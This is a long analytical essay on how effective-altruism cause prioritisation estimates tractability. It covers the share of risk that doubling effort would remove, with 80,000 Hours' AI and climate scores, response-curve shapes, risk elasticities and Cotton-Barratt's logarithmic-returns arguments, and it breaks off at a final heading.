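# How much doubling effort reduces risk in AI safety and climate mitigation

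## What the doubling question asks

Cause prioritisation means comparing large problems, such as malaria, factory farming or climate change, to work out where extra money or labour would do the most good. Charitable funders do it when choosing what to fund, and individuals do it, usually less formally, when choosing a career. Much of the vocabulary comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the best ways of helping others. The movement's standard framework has three factors: importance (how much good it would do to solve the whole problem), tractability (how readily the problem yields to work) and neglectedness (how little work it already gets).

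Tractability is the awkward one. Analysts can count dollars and staff, and they can at least try to count deaths, but "how readily" has no obvious unit. One way to supply a unit appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a methods article from a non-profit that gives career advice. Imagine that direct effort on the problem doubled, direct effort being the work of people who are deliberately trying to solve it. Then "what fraction of the remaining problem would we expect to solve?" Call that fraction f. (80,000 Hours' own name for this factor is solvability, and its name for importance is scale.)

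AI safety and climate change are both largely problems of risk, so f is the share of the remaining risk that doubling the effort would remove. People who work on AI safety mostly mean existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* defines existential risk similarly. It also gives a reason to treat climate change differently, which is that warming is likely to do enormous damage but unlikely to end civilisation. So 1% of "the problem" can be a different kind of quantity in each case, and a comparison of the two fractions has to account for that.

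### How the three factors multiply

A donor or job-seeker wants to know the marginal effect of their contribution, which is the change that one more unit of effort causes, given what everyone else is already spending. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) calls the "on the margin" qualifier crucial. Even a vast problem can be a poor use of the next dollar if others have already funded the cheap improvements.

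Nobody can easily estimate good done per extra dollar in one go. The framework splits it into three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness. "Share of problem solved" is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "Proportional increase in effort" cancels in the same way between the second and the third. The product is good done per extra dollar, the original quantity.

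It may help to read the product from right to left. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase in effort in a field that spends $100 million, but only a 0.01% increase in one that spends $10 billion. Tractability (f) converts that percentage into a share of the problem solved, and importance converts the share into good done. If V is the value of solving the whole problem and E is current effort, the product is V × f ÷ E.

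That last expression is a simplification, because the fraction f describes a whole doubling while the donor funds only a small part of one. Dividing by E spreads the effect evenly over every dollar in the doubling. If people take the best opportunities first, the early dollars achieve more than this average and the late ones less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, with each doubling achieving the same amount. On that assumption, the average is a reasonable guide to what the next dollar achieves.

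### A worked example

In an invented example, an existential risk is 10%, the world spends $100 million on reducing it over the period in question, and f is 1%. Doubling the effort costs another $100 million and removes 1% of the risk, or 0.1 percentage points, so the risk falls from 10% to 9.9%. On average, each extra $1 million removes 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000.

If f is 10% instead and everything else stays the same, doubling removes a full percentage point, so the risk falls to 9% and each extra $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000. The case for funding the work is then ten times as strong, as it would be if f had stayed at 1% and the field had started with only $10 million.

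The 1% is a fraction of the existing risk, so reading it as one percentage point overstates the benefit tenfold in this example. It is also a mistake to dismiss 1% as too small to matter. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff notes that 80,000 Hours had put the figure for AI risk at 1%, and calls the number so negligible that effective altruists should reconsider the cause. But no one can judge a cause from f without multiplying it by the other two factors. If the invented catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, removing 0.1 percentage points of risk saves eight million lives in expectation, at about $12 each, though there are good reasons to doubt these inputs.

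### The rubric

80,000 Hours turned the fraction into a score out of eight. The right-hand column below applies each row to the invented risk.

| Solvability score | Share of the remaining problem that a doubling would solve | A 10% risk falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 1% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 9.99% |
| 0 | 0.01% | 9.999% |

A two-point difference in score means a tenfold difference in f, because the score equals 8 plus twice the base-10 logarithm of f. One point is therefore a multiple of about 3.2. The rubrics for the other two factors are also logarithmic. 80,000 Hours says it chose this design because the raw quantities differ too much for an ordinary scale (by its figures, about $300 billion a year for global health against under $100 million for factory farming), and because logarithms let one add the three scores instead of multiplying three numbers.

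The invented example is a fair test of whether the arithmetic is consistent. Removing a 10% extinction risk scores 16 for scale, $100 million of annual spending scores 6 for neglectedness, and an f of 1% scores 4, for a total of 26. In 80,000 Hours' conversion table, a total of 24 means that one extra worker cuts existential risk by 0.00001%, and a total of 28 means 0.001%, so 26 should mean 0.0001%. The neglectedness rubric treats $100 million as equivalent to 1,000 full-time staff. Dividing the 0.1 percentage points from the doubling among 1,000 new staff also gives 0.0001 percentage points per worker.

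The score is also an expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the entire problem and a certain 10% reduction both score 6. This matters for research problems because an f of 1% could mean steady small gains or a 1% chance of a complete solution, and progress in the field would look very different from year to year in the two cases.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems' total scores differ by four points or more, and it considers a gap of three or less a close call. A tenfold error in f changes the total by two points, half of that four-point margin. The organisation also says it does not believe the largest gaps its scores produce, which reach a factor of 10,000.

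### Where the question came from

Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, according to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky's version was a set of considerations to weigh and had no units to cancel. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, worked out the quantitative definitions in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted them.

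Until early 2017, 80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively, by judging how promising the work looked. In February of that year, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80000_Hours, 2017) redefined solvability as the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. As a guide to the new scale, a doubling might cut the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, and by only 1% where it is slow. The organisation gave a mathematical reason for the change, saying that the new definition made the model cleaner and required fewer assumptions. The definition made clear what to estimate but added no evidence for the estimate, and the organisation conceded that scores were still difficult to assign.

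### The scores for AI and for extreme climate risk

The AI score is still available in a profile by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which cites spending for 2017 and which the website American Security Today reposted. Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence in the next 100 years at between 1% and 10%, and gave the problem 15 out of 16 for scale. He gave it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, based on annual funding of $10 million, and 4 out of 8 for solvability, noting that doubling effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. The profile gives no calculation for the 1%. Wiblin also argues that early progress could be quite rapid, because few people have yet looked for the easy discoveries, and that nobody knows how fast progress can be.

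A later version appears in a forum answer to OmariZi, who had asked why 80,000 Hours ranked some problems above others with similar-sounding ratings. The answer quotes a summary of the AI profile in which the risk is something like 10%, funding is on the order of $100 million a year, and a doubling would cut the most serious risks by around 1%, though the organisation calls itself "highly uncertain" about that last figure. The funding estimate had therefore grown tenfold while f stayed the same. Logarithmic returns would predict roughly that, but f would also be unchanged if nobody had revisited it, and the summary doesn't show which explanation is right.

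The climate change figure comes second-hand. *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (Martin Hare Robertson, 2019) quotes the profile that 80,000 Hours published in April 2016. 80,000 Hours gave solvability 4 out of 8, commenting that free-riding makes coordination between countries difficult, while some options, such as efficiency, are straightforward. Hare Robertson read the 4 as 1%, as the later rubric directs, and argued for a 6, or 10%. But the profile predates the 2017 redefinition, so the 4 was probably a general impression, which the later rubric converts to 1%. As 80,000 Hours' *New report* explained when the profile came out, it dealt only with the tail risks of climate change, meaning the small chance of very large temperature increases with catastrophic consequences.

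AI risk and extreme climate risk therefore received the same tractability score, but nothing in these documents suggests that 80,000 Hours had a rule of treating them as equal. The scores came from separate profiles, each with its own comment, and a tie is unremarkable on such a coarse scale. If assessors round to the nearest whole point, a 4 covers any f from about 0.6% to 1.8%. If they use only the even-numbered rows, it covers 0.3% to 3%, so two problems could differ tenfold in tractability and still share a score.

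Because the two problems have the same f, it drops out of the comparison and the other factors decide the ranking. Climate change scored 2 for neglectedness and AI scored 8, a six-point difference that corresponds to a factor of a thousand in AI's favour. If climate change's solvability score had been 6 instead of 4, that advantage would have shrunk to a factor of a hundred. AI would still have ranked higher, other things being equal, but a one-line judgement about solvability can change the comparison tenfold.

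### After the numbers

80,000 Hours no longer publishes such scores in its rankings. Writing as its website director, Arden Koehler said in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* that the rough calculations behind the scores had not really been driving the organisation's views, and that the scores gave "a misleading sense of precision". The rankings now rest on staff discussion, surveys of advisers and one person's judgement about how to combine them, although Koehler said the framework's three factors still substantially shape the result.

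The profiles have also moved from percentages to words. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* says that finding ways to develop the technology safely "may well be tractable". 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* rates its subject as more tractable than many other global catastrophic risks, because emissions give a clear measure of success and people have long experience of what works. This is some evidence against assuming by default that the two problems are equally tractable, though the comparison doesn't name AI. When 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top category in 2024, its headline reasons were the money already going into the problem (some $1.265 trillion a year), the progress already made, and the lower risk of extinction, rather than low tractability.

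80,000 Hours still uses the doubling question. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of its current career guide, asks readers to pick two problems, imagine that investment in each doubled, and roughly guess how much of each would be solved.

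## The curves that a doubling figure can stand for

A response curve is a graph of remaining risk against effort. An estimate of f gives two points on that curve: today's risk at today's effort, and the lower risk at twice that effort. Many curves pass through both points, and they can differ considerably in how much risk an extra dollar would remove, and far more in how much a tenfold increase in effort would.

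Let k be effort as a multiple of today's effort, so k is 1 now and 2 after a doubling. Let R be the remaining risk as a share of today's risk. All the curves in this table have an f of 10%.

| Curve | Remaining risk R | With f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant returns per unit | 1 − f(k − 1) | 1 − 0.1(k − 1) |
| Logarithmic returns | 1 − f log₂ k | 1 − 0.1 log₂ k |
| Constant risk elasticity | k^(−ε) | k^(−0.152) |
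| Exponential decline to a risk floor | b + (1 − b)e^(−a(k − 1)) | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^(k − 1) |
| S-shaped | (m + 1) ÷ (m + k^n), with n above 1 | 27 ÷ (26 + k²) |

Here ε is the risk elasticity, b is the floor as a share of today's risk, a is the speed of the decline towards that floor, and m and n set the shape of the S-curve. The formulas for constant and logarithmic returns apply only until R reaches zero.

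Constant returns mean that the millionth dollar removes as much risk as the first. A forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives the example of a heap of rubbish in a back yard, where the cost of hauling rises roughly in line with the amount hauled. Neglectedness is beside the point for such a problem, and an analyst can simply ask what share each dollar solves. (A commenter objected that only so many trucks fit in a yard, so returns diminish even there.)

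With logarithmic returns, which 80,000 Hours thinks are most likely, each doubling of effort removes the same share of the original risk, whereas with a constant risk elasticity it removes the same share of the remaining risk.

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the floor curve in a model of optimal spending. In the model, extinction risk is δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx), where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, N people each spend x, and α measures how effective the spending is. Spending can reduce only the fraction φ of the risk. The rest, (1 − φ)δ₀, is the risk floor. The version in the table counts extra effort from today's level and arbitrarily sets the floor at half of today's risk.

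On the S-shaped curve, each extra dollar achieves more than the one before until effort reaches about 2.9 times today's level, and less after that.

| Curve | Risk left at 2× effort | At 4× | At 11× | At 1,024× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns per unit | 90% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic returns | 90% | 80% | 65% | 0% |
| Constant risk elasticity | 90% | 81% | 69% | 35% |
| Decline to a risk floor | 90% | 76% | 55% | 50% |
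| S-shaped | 90% | 64% | 18% | under 0.01% |

If a field now spends $100 million, the 11× column shows the effect of spending an extra $1 billion. The extra money would remove about 31% of the risk if the elasticity is constant, 82% on the S-shaped curve, and all of it under constant returns. An assessor who has given only the doubling figure hasn't specified which curve applies.

### From a doubling figure to an elasticity

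Economists usually describe responsiveness with an elasticity instead of a doubling. The risk elasticity is the percentage fall in risk for a one per cent rise in effort, or in symbols

ε = −(dR/dE) × (E ÷ R)

Jones defines the elasticity of extinction risk with respect to spending in just this way. It is the doubling question asked about a very small increase. If ε is the same at every level of effort, then R is proportional to E^(−ε), and a doubling multiplies the risk by 2^(−ε). The fraction removed is therefore

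f = 1 − 2^(−ε), which rearranges to ε = −log₂(1 − f)

| f | Risk elasticity ε | Doublings needed to halve the risk | Risk left after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00144 | 693 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 0.0145 | 69 | 90.4% |
| 10% | 0.152 | 6.6 | 34.9% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

Only the bottom row is a proportional reduction, in which risk falls in inverse proportion to effort. It is easy to assume this relationship by accident, because "one per cent more effort, one per cent less risk" implies that a doubling halves the risk. That would score about 7.4 out of 8 on 80,000 Hours' rubric. The organisation's 1% figure for AI corresponds to an elasticity some 70 times smaller. When f is small, ε is about 1.44 times f.

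The meaning of an elasticity also depends on which quantity it describes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the paper's example, the pace of capability research has an elasticity of 1/2 with respect to compute, so halving that research's share of compute cuts its pace to about 71% of its former value. This elasticity describes research output, and converting it into a risk figure takes at least one more step.

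In the safety-learning curve from a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. Quadrupling that share makes learning 1.5 times as fast, and the same formula gives about 1.21 times for a doubling. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same family of models, adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to the stock of safety knowledge halves the hazard at a given capability and pace.

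Together, the two make f depend on how much would be learned at the baseline level of effort. If baseline learning would have added 0.69 to the stock, doubling the safety share adds another 0.14, and the hazard falls by about 13%. If baseline learning would have added twice as much, the same doubling cuts the hazard by about 25%, even though the learning curve is identical. The square root and the even split are assumptions made to run the model, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

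### Ten doublings

"Each doubling solves 10%" can mean that each doubling of effort removes 10% of the original risk or 10% of the remaining risk. The gap between the two readings widens as effort grows. After ten doublings, which multiply effort by 1,024, the first reading leaves no risk, while the second leaves about 35% of the original (0.9^10).

80,000 Hours' definition covers only one doubling, for which the two readings agree, though its word "remaining" may suggest the compounding version. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds the gains from each doubling instead of compounding them. It takes 10% per doubling as a baseline and treats a problem ten times less tractable as one that needs ten doublings to get 10% done. The choice hardly matters for that problem, since compounding at 1% per doubling removes 9.6% after ten doublings instead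 of 10%.

If each doubling removes the same amount of risk, f can't stay constant. In the logarithmic case f is 10% for the first doubling, 11.1% for the next (a tenth of the original risk out of the nine tenths left), and 100% for the last. On the floor curve f rises and then falls, at roughly 10%, 16%, 20%, 14% and 3% for the first five doublings. So an estimate of f that was right when a field was small may be wrong after the field grows.

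One commenter on the post asked whether similar tractability means that people could solve most problems completely without much trouble. Even on the additive reading, ten doublings would multiply annual spending by 1,024. A field that spends $100 million a year would need about $102 billion. Work on climate change, at the $1.265 trillion a year that 80,000 Hours cites, would need more than ten times the world's annual economic output.

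### The next dollar and the next billion

To work out what a small addition does, a donor needs the slope of the curve at k = 1.

Under logarithmic returns, the share of risk removed is f log₂ k. The slope of this curve is f ÷ (k ln 2), which falls from about 1.44f at k = 1 to about 0.72f at k = 2 and averages f over the doubling. The first extra dollar therefore removes about 1.44 times as much risk as the average extra dollar, and the last removes about 0.72 times as much.

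In the earlier invented case, an extra $1 million removes 0.001 percentage points of risk on average. If returns are logarithmic, the first $1 million removes about 0.00144 points and the hundredth about 0.00072, so V × f ÷ E understates the next donor's effect by nearly a third. This correction is small compared with a possible tenfold error in f, and it depends on the curve. With f at 10%, the first dollar achieves 1.52 times the average under constant elasticity, 1.12 times on the floor curve, exactly the average under constant returns, and 0.74 times on the S-shaped curve.

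The forum essay *concave and convex altruism* includes the correction from the start. It writes total impact as S × T × ln(inputs), where S is the value of solving the whole problem and T is f ÷ ln 2, or 1.44f. Differentiating gives a marginal impact of S × T ÷ inputs, which is the familiar three-factor product S × T × N if neglectedness N is 1 ÷ inputs. The essay warns that the result is tidy largely because someone chose the logarithm to make it so, and that the product would be inaccurate if progress followed another curve.

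For a large programme, the reduction is the risk at the start minus the risk at the end. Multiplying the starting slope by the size of the programme greatly overstates it. With f at 10% and a $100 million field, that method implies that an extra $1 billion removes 144% of the risk, while the logarithmic curve gives 35%. Conversely, a donor who applies the programme's average, 3.5% of the risk per $100 million, to the next small gift understates that gift's effect about fourfold.

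### Why a harder problem can deserve more people

A staff member at 80,000 Hours has described a puzzle that comes up in career advising. The adviser thinks each extra person will make slower progress on, say, climate change than the listener thinks, and so suggests working on something else. The listener replies that if progress is so slow, surely the problem needs more effort. The reply is reasonable, and both can be right.

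Suppose two risks are 10% each. With n extra workers, the easier risk falls to 10% × e^(−n/100) and the harder one to 10% × e^(−n/1000). Both decline exponentially toward zero.

| Extra workers already in place on each risk | Next worker on the easier risk removes | Next worker on the harder risk removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 256 | 0.0077 points | 0.0077 points |
| 691 | 0.0001 points | 0.005 points |
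| 4,605 | almost nothing | 0.0001 points |

Suppose the stakes are so high that a worker is worth hiring if they remove at least 0.0001 percentage points of risk, or one chance in a million. A planner who could assign everyone would put 691 extra people on the easier risk and 4,605 on the harder one. The harder risk would get nearly seven times as many people, even though the first extra person there removes only a tenth as much risk.

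The listener in the coaching session is thinking about the planner's total, while the adviser is thinking about one person who takes everyone else's choices as given. That person should join the easier problem now. Once about 256 extra people have joined each problem, the next person should join the harder one, because the easy gains are gone and most of the harder risk remains.

Whether a harder risk deserves more total effort depends heavily on the stakes, though, because the extra effort is justified only when solving the problem is worth the cost. If a worker had to remove at least 0.02 points to be worth hiring, the planner would send 161 people to the easier risk and nobody to the harder one.

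An easy and important problem tends to attract people, so someone who spends a decade acquiring skills for it may find that others have already done most of the work. Skills that transfer between problems are safer in that case.

### How fast returns diminish

Several of these curves belong to the family that economists call isoelastic. In this family, the value of the next dollar is proportional to E^(−η), where E is total effort and η (eta) is the percentage by which that value falls when E rises by one per cent. Each doubling then achieves 2^(1 − η) times as much as the one before.

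| η | A doubling achieves, relative to the one before | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | Constant returns per unit |
| 0.375 | 1.54 times | Diminishing, but slower than logarithmic |
| 1 | The same | Logarithmic returns |
| 1.152 | 0.9 times | Constant risk elasticity with f = 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 times | Proportional reduction |

A constant risk elasticity of ε is the case η = 1 + ε, so it closely resembles logarithmic returns when ε is small.

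According to *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that it used an η of 0.375 to model returns at GiveWell, which recommends charities, and later that it tended to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic (η = 1) by default. If two fields lie on the same curve and one has a hundredth of the other's funding, the next dollar does 100 times as much good in the smaller field when η is 1, but only about 5.6 times as much when η is 0.375. One criticism in the forum essay *against neglectedness* is that a neglectedness score ignores how steeply returns diminish, even though the score is relevant only because they diminish.

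The post on Pareto distributions derives η from the spread of available opportunities. It assumes that the amount of money that can go to opportunities better than x follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few opportunities are vastly better than the rest. This amount is (x_m ÷ x)^α, where x_m is a constant. If a funder takes the best opportunities first and has spent E, the next one is worth x_m × E^(−1/α), so η equals 1/α. Returns are logarithmic when α is 1, and GiveWell's η of 0.375 corresponds to an α of about 2.7. When α is smaller, the best opportunities stand further above the others, and returns fall faster once those are funded.

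According to the post, the power law is attractive partly because it makes the mathematics easy. A commenter pointed out that if funders have already taken the best opportunities in every field, the remaining ones may all be about equally good. The curve near today's spending would then be closer to constant returns than the full distribution implies.

None of these formulas should be extrapolated to zero effort. As another commenter noticed, when η is 1 or more, the first dollar ever spent would achieve an infinite amount. For risks, the results can become absurd well above zero spending. Suppose a field spends $100 million, the risk is 10%, and risk is inversely proportional to spending. Cutting the budget to $10 million would then make catastrophe certain, so it is worth checking whether that is believable before proposing an elasticity of 1.

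### When returns increase

Isoelastic curves with a positive η all have diminishing returns, but many real projects have increasing returns at first. *concave and convex altruism* lists the usual causes, including fixed costs, specialisation, networks that become more useful as they grow, and projects that are worth little until they are complete. For example, a mining company that has to dig through rock to reach gold gets almost nothing for its early effort, then a great deal, then less as the seam runs out.

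A commenter on the 100x post gives COVID vaccines as an example. When the virus emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the problem was completely neglected. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had no appreciable chance of solving it, because $2 million couldn't pay for distribution to billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had an appreciable chance. Another commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause to fund and found no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to send the money. In both cases f is tiny at first because the field is so small, and we can infer little from that about a later doubling.

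Increasing returns have limits. *Increasing returns to effort are common* argues that they are widespread, but guesses that the time taken by naive coordination grows with the square of a team's size. For example, if everyone on a team gives an update and everyone listens, doubling the team quadruples the total time spent. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area, and possible at very small scales, though it isn't sure even of that.

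Where returns increase, it is no longer safe to fund whichever project gains most from the next dollar. In *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008) study how to divide a fixed budget among projects whose marginal productivity rises and then falls, a shape they call common when the output is a probability. They find that a budget below some threshold should all go to one project. The same is true of the S-shaped curve from the start of this section. Suppose two equal risks are each on that curve, with $100 million of effort each. Spending an extra $200 million on one risk removes 23% of it, while splitting the money removes only 10% of each. With an extra $1 billion, splitting removes much more risk in total, 56% of each instead of 82% of one.

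The extreme case is a problem whose benefit comes only when it is fully solved. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses the example of a theorem, where 99 steps of a 100-step proof are worth far less than all 100 if nobody ever finds the last. If everyone knew the total effort the proof needed, the response curve would be a single jump, and f would be 100% if a doubling reached the jump and zero if it didn't. Usually nobody knows the effort needed. The proof might take another six months, or it might take more than three centuries, so we can only average over the places where the jump might be. The resulting curve of *expected* progress can slope quite gently.

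## Why each doubling might achieve about the same

The main argument for logarithmic returns starts, like the theorem example, from not knowing how hard a problem is. Cotton-Barratt, who worked out the quantitative version of the three factors, makes it in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His examples are building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics and producing a machine superintelligence. Nobody can estimate how hard these are, even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is hard too, but somebody could estimate the cost decently. He argues that people who are this unsure of a problem's difficulty should expect each doubling of effort to have about the same chance of success.

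### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D and is solved all at once, when people have spent D on it. He grants that resources aren't all alike and that luck plays a part. As with the theorem, the chance of success still rises smoothly, because nobody knows how large D is.

How it rises depends on what we believe about D. Cotton-Barratt has in mind cases where no tenfold range of difficulty, such as $10 million to $100 million, deserves more than about a 30% probability. He argues that a belief this vague should look fairly smooth and wide on a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten takes up the same width. He approximates it with a flat box. The box begins at x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and ends at y, the most that could plausibly be necessary. Every doubling between x and y is equally likely to contain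 D, which makes the belief log-uniform. If z is all the effort that people have put in so far, then

chance of success by z = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

In an invented example, solving a problem could cost anything from $1 million to $100 billion. That range spans five factors of ten, each equally likely to contain the true cost. Spending $100 million covers two of the five, so the chance of success is 40%. Each doubling within the range adds 6 percentage points, whether it costs $1 million or $1 billion. Each extra dollar adds 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x)) to the chance of success, where z is total spending so far and x and y are the lowest and highest possible costs. The amount added by each extra dollar therefore halves whenever total spending doubles.

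Now suppose people have spent the $100 million and failed. Cotton-Barratt cuts off the part of the box below $100 million and scales up the rest so that it adds to 100%. The chance that the next doubling succeeds is then ln 2 ÷ ln(y ÷ z), which is 10% because a thousandfold range remains. Surprisingly, failure has raised the chance from 6% to 10%. This happens because the upper limit hasn't moved, so anyone who is certain that $100 billion will be enough has to become more hopeful as spending approaches that amount.

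The model does not need an upper limit. Cotton-Barratt argues that if we know nothing about the scale of the difficulty, our belief should follow a power law, which becomes a Pareto distribution after a failure at z. He credits Fallenstein and Mennen with proposing this model for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. The next dollar has an α ÷ z chance of success, where a small α means that D may well be enormous. The next doubling has a 1 − 2^(−α) chance of success, however much people have already spent. This is the constant-elasticity curve again, with α in place of ε, so a 10% chance per doubling requires an α of 0.152.

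Few people have an intuition about α, and Cotton-Barratt thinks a plausible upper limit is easier to come up with. The Pareto model also assumes the problem can certainly be solved, which isn't true of every problem. Both models give extra money a small chance of solving the problem immediately, even when it has none. For example, another $100 spent on fusion today will not produce a reactor today. Cotton-Barratt thinks this matters less than it seems to, because extra money should be judged by how it changes the eventual outcome.

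### What 10% and 1% imply about difficulty

To connect this with f, suppose that a catastrophe will happen unless people solve a problem by some deadline, and that on current plans they will have spent z by then. The remaining risk is the chance that D is greater than z. Doubling the total removes the part of that risk where D lies between z and 2z. As a share of the remaining risk,

f = ln 2 ÷ ln(y ÷ z)

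which is the same expression as the chance of success after a failure.

| Upper limit on difficulty, as a multiple of z | f |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 5% |
| 10 billion | 3% |
| 10^30 | 1% |

Because f depends on the logarithm of the range of possible difficulty, even enormous differences in that range change f fairly little. A very low f is therefore hard to justify by ignorance alone. If a field has spent $100 million, an f of 1% would put the upper limit on difficulty at $10^38, which is very roughly 10^24 years of world economic output. An f of 0.1% would require the range to span a factor of about 10^301.

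So anyone who gives 1% probably has some other reason. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, writes tractability as

k = θ × p ÷ ln(y ÷ z)

where p is the chance that people will have succeeded by the time they have spent y, and θ (theta) is a correction for cases where the box is a bad description. A doubling then achieves about k × ln 2. For a perpetual motion machine, p is close to zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but we can be confident that it won't happen soon, so θ is close to zero. If the box is a fair description and spans a factor of 1,000, f falls to 1% when p is 10%. The 1% that 80,000 Hours gave to AI risk would therefore suit someone who saw about a 90% chance that this line of work is a dead end, though its profile doesn't offer that reasoning.

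Two people with identical beliefs about difficulty could also give figures of 10% and 1% because they are doubling different things. In these formulas z is all the effort to date, while someone who imagines doubling a field will often think of its annual budget. In a field that grows by 10% a year, total past spending is about 11 times the current year's, so doubling the budget for one year adds only 9% to the total. With a thousandfold range of difficulty, that extra spending has a 1.3% chance of success, compared with 10% for doubling the total.

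Cotton-Barratt concludes from the logarithmic relationship that tractability may matter less than importance and neglectedness. He considers a sole funder who could otherwise earn 3% interest. If the funder sees at least an even chance of success within 1,000 times the research done so far, total spending should reach about twice the annual benefit of a solution. If the funder sees a two-thirds chance within 100 times the research so far, it should reach about four times that benefit. These quite different beliefs about difficulty change the right budget by only a factor of two.

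Cotton-Barratt also makes a rough estimate for fusion. He assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what has been spent so far. The expected benefit per extra dollar is p × B ÷ (R × ln(y ÷ z)), where p is the chance of success, B is the annual benefit, R is annual spending, and y ÷ z is the multiple of past spending, in this case 100. This comes to $22. If the multiple is 10,000 instead, the benefit is $11, so a hundredfold change in difficulty affects the estimate no more than a twofold error in annual spending. But p is outside the logarithm, and if the chance of success is 5% instead of 50%, the benefit falls to about $2. Cotton-Barratt therefore limits his reassurance to problems that are plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy.

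### Fields with many problems

For a single problem, only the expected returns are logarithmic, because the actual progress comes in one jump. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt argues that actual progress should be roughly logarithmic in an area with many separate problems, such as a research field. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns.

His argument depends on three assumptions. The problems must range in difficulty fairly smoothly over several factors of ten. Harder problems must not be systematically more or less valuable than easier ones. No single discovery can be worth far more than the next best, because most of the progress would then come from that one discovery.

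Suppose a field has thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million and ten cost $100 million. Researchers who start with the cheapest will have solved ten problems after spending $10 million, twenty after $110 million and thirty after $1.11 billion. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending solves ten more problems, so each doubling solves about three, or 10% of the field. A single problem with a thousandfold range of difficulty also gave 10% per doubling, because the probability was spread over three factors of ten, as the problems are here.

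Real researchers often don't know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt compares three orders of work:

- In optimal selection, people know everything and start with the highest ratio of benefit to cost.
- In difficulty-based selection, they know only the costs and start with the cheapest problem.
- In naive selection, they know nothing and divide their effort equally among all the unsolved problems.

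He expects reality to lie somewhere between perfect knowledge and none. Optimal selection also gives roughly logarithmic returns, because ratios of benefit to cost spread over several factors of ten when the problems' difficulties do. Under naive selection, the easiest problems are still solved first, but returns diminish a little more slowly.

To see how much more slowly, he built a simple spreadsheet model with 100 equally valuable problems. The first costs 1 unit and each of the others costs 5% more than the one before. Under naive selection, researchers solve 16 problems after 200 units, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.9. Filling in the intermediate points for the 100-problem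 version gives 17, 20 and 23 problems solved in the three doublings from 250 to 2,000 units. These numbers are close enough to equal for a rough estimate, although they are clearly rising.

Cotton-Barratt suspects that even this departure is mostly an artefact of the shrinking list of open problems, which gives each remaining problem a larger share of the effort. In most real fields, more work seems to open up more questions, though he suggests the classification of finite simple groups, a huge project in mathematics, as a possible exception. He does expect the approximation to fail near the beginning and end of a field.

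The assumption about value seems the weakest of the three. Cotton-Barratt says that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the biggest benefits, in which case returns would diminish faster than logarithmically. The benefits of work on a risk may also not add up in the way the model needs. If a system has 30 flaws and any one of them would probably cause a catastrophe, fixing 29 of them leaves most of the risk.

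### The hundredfold range

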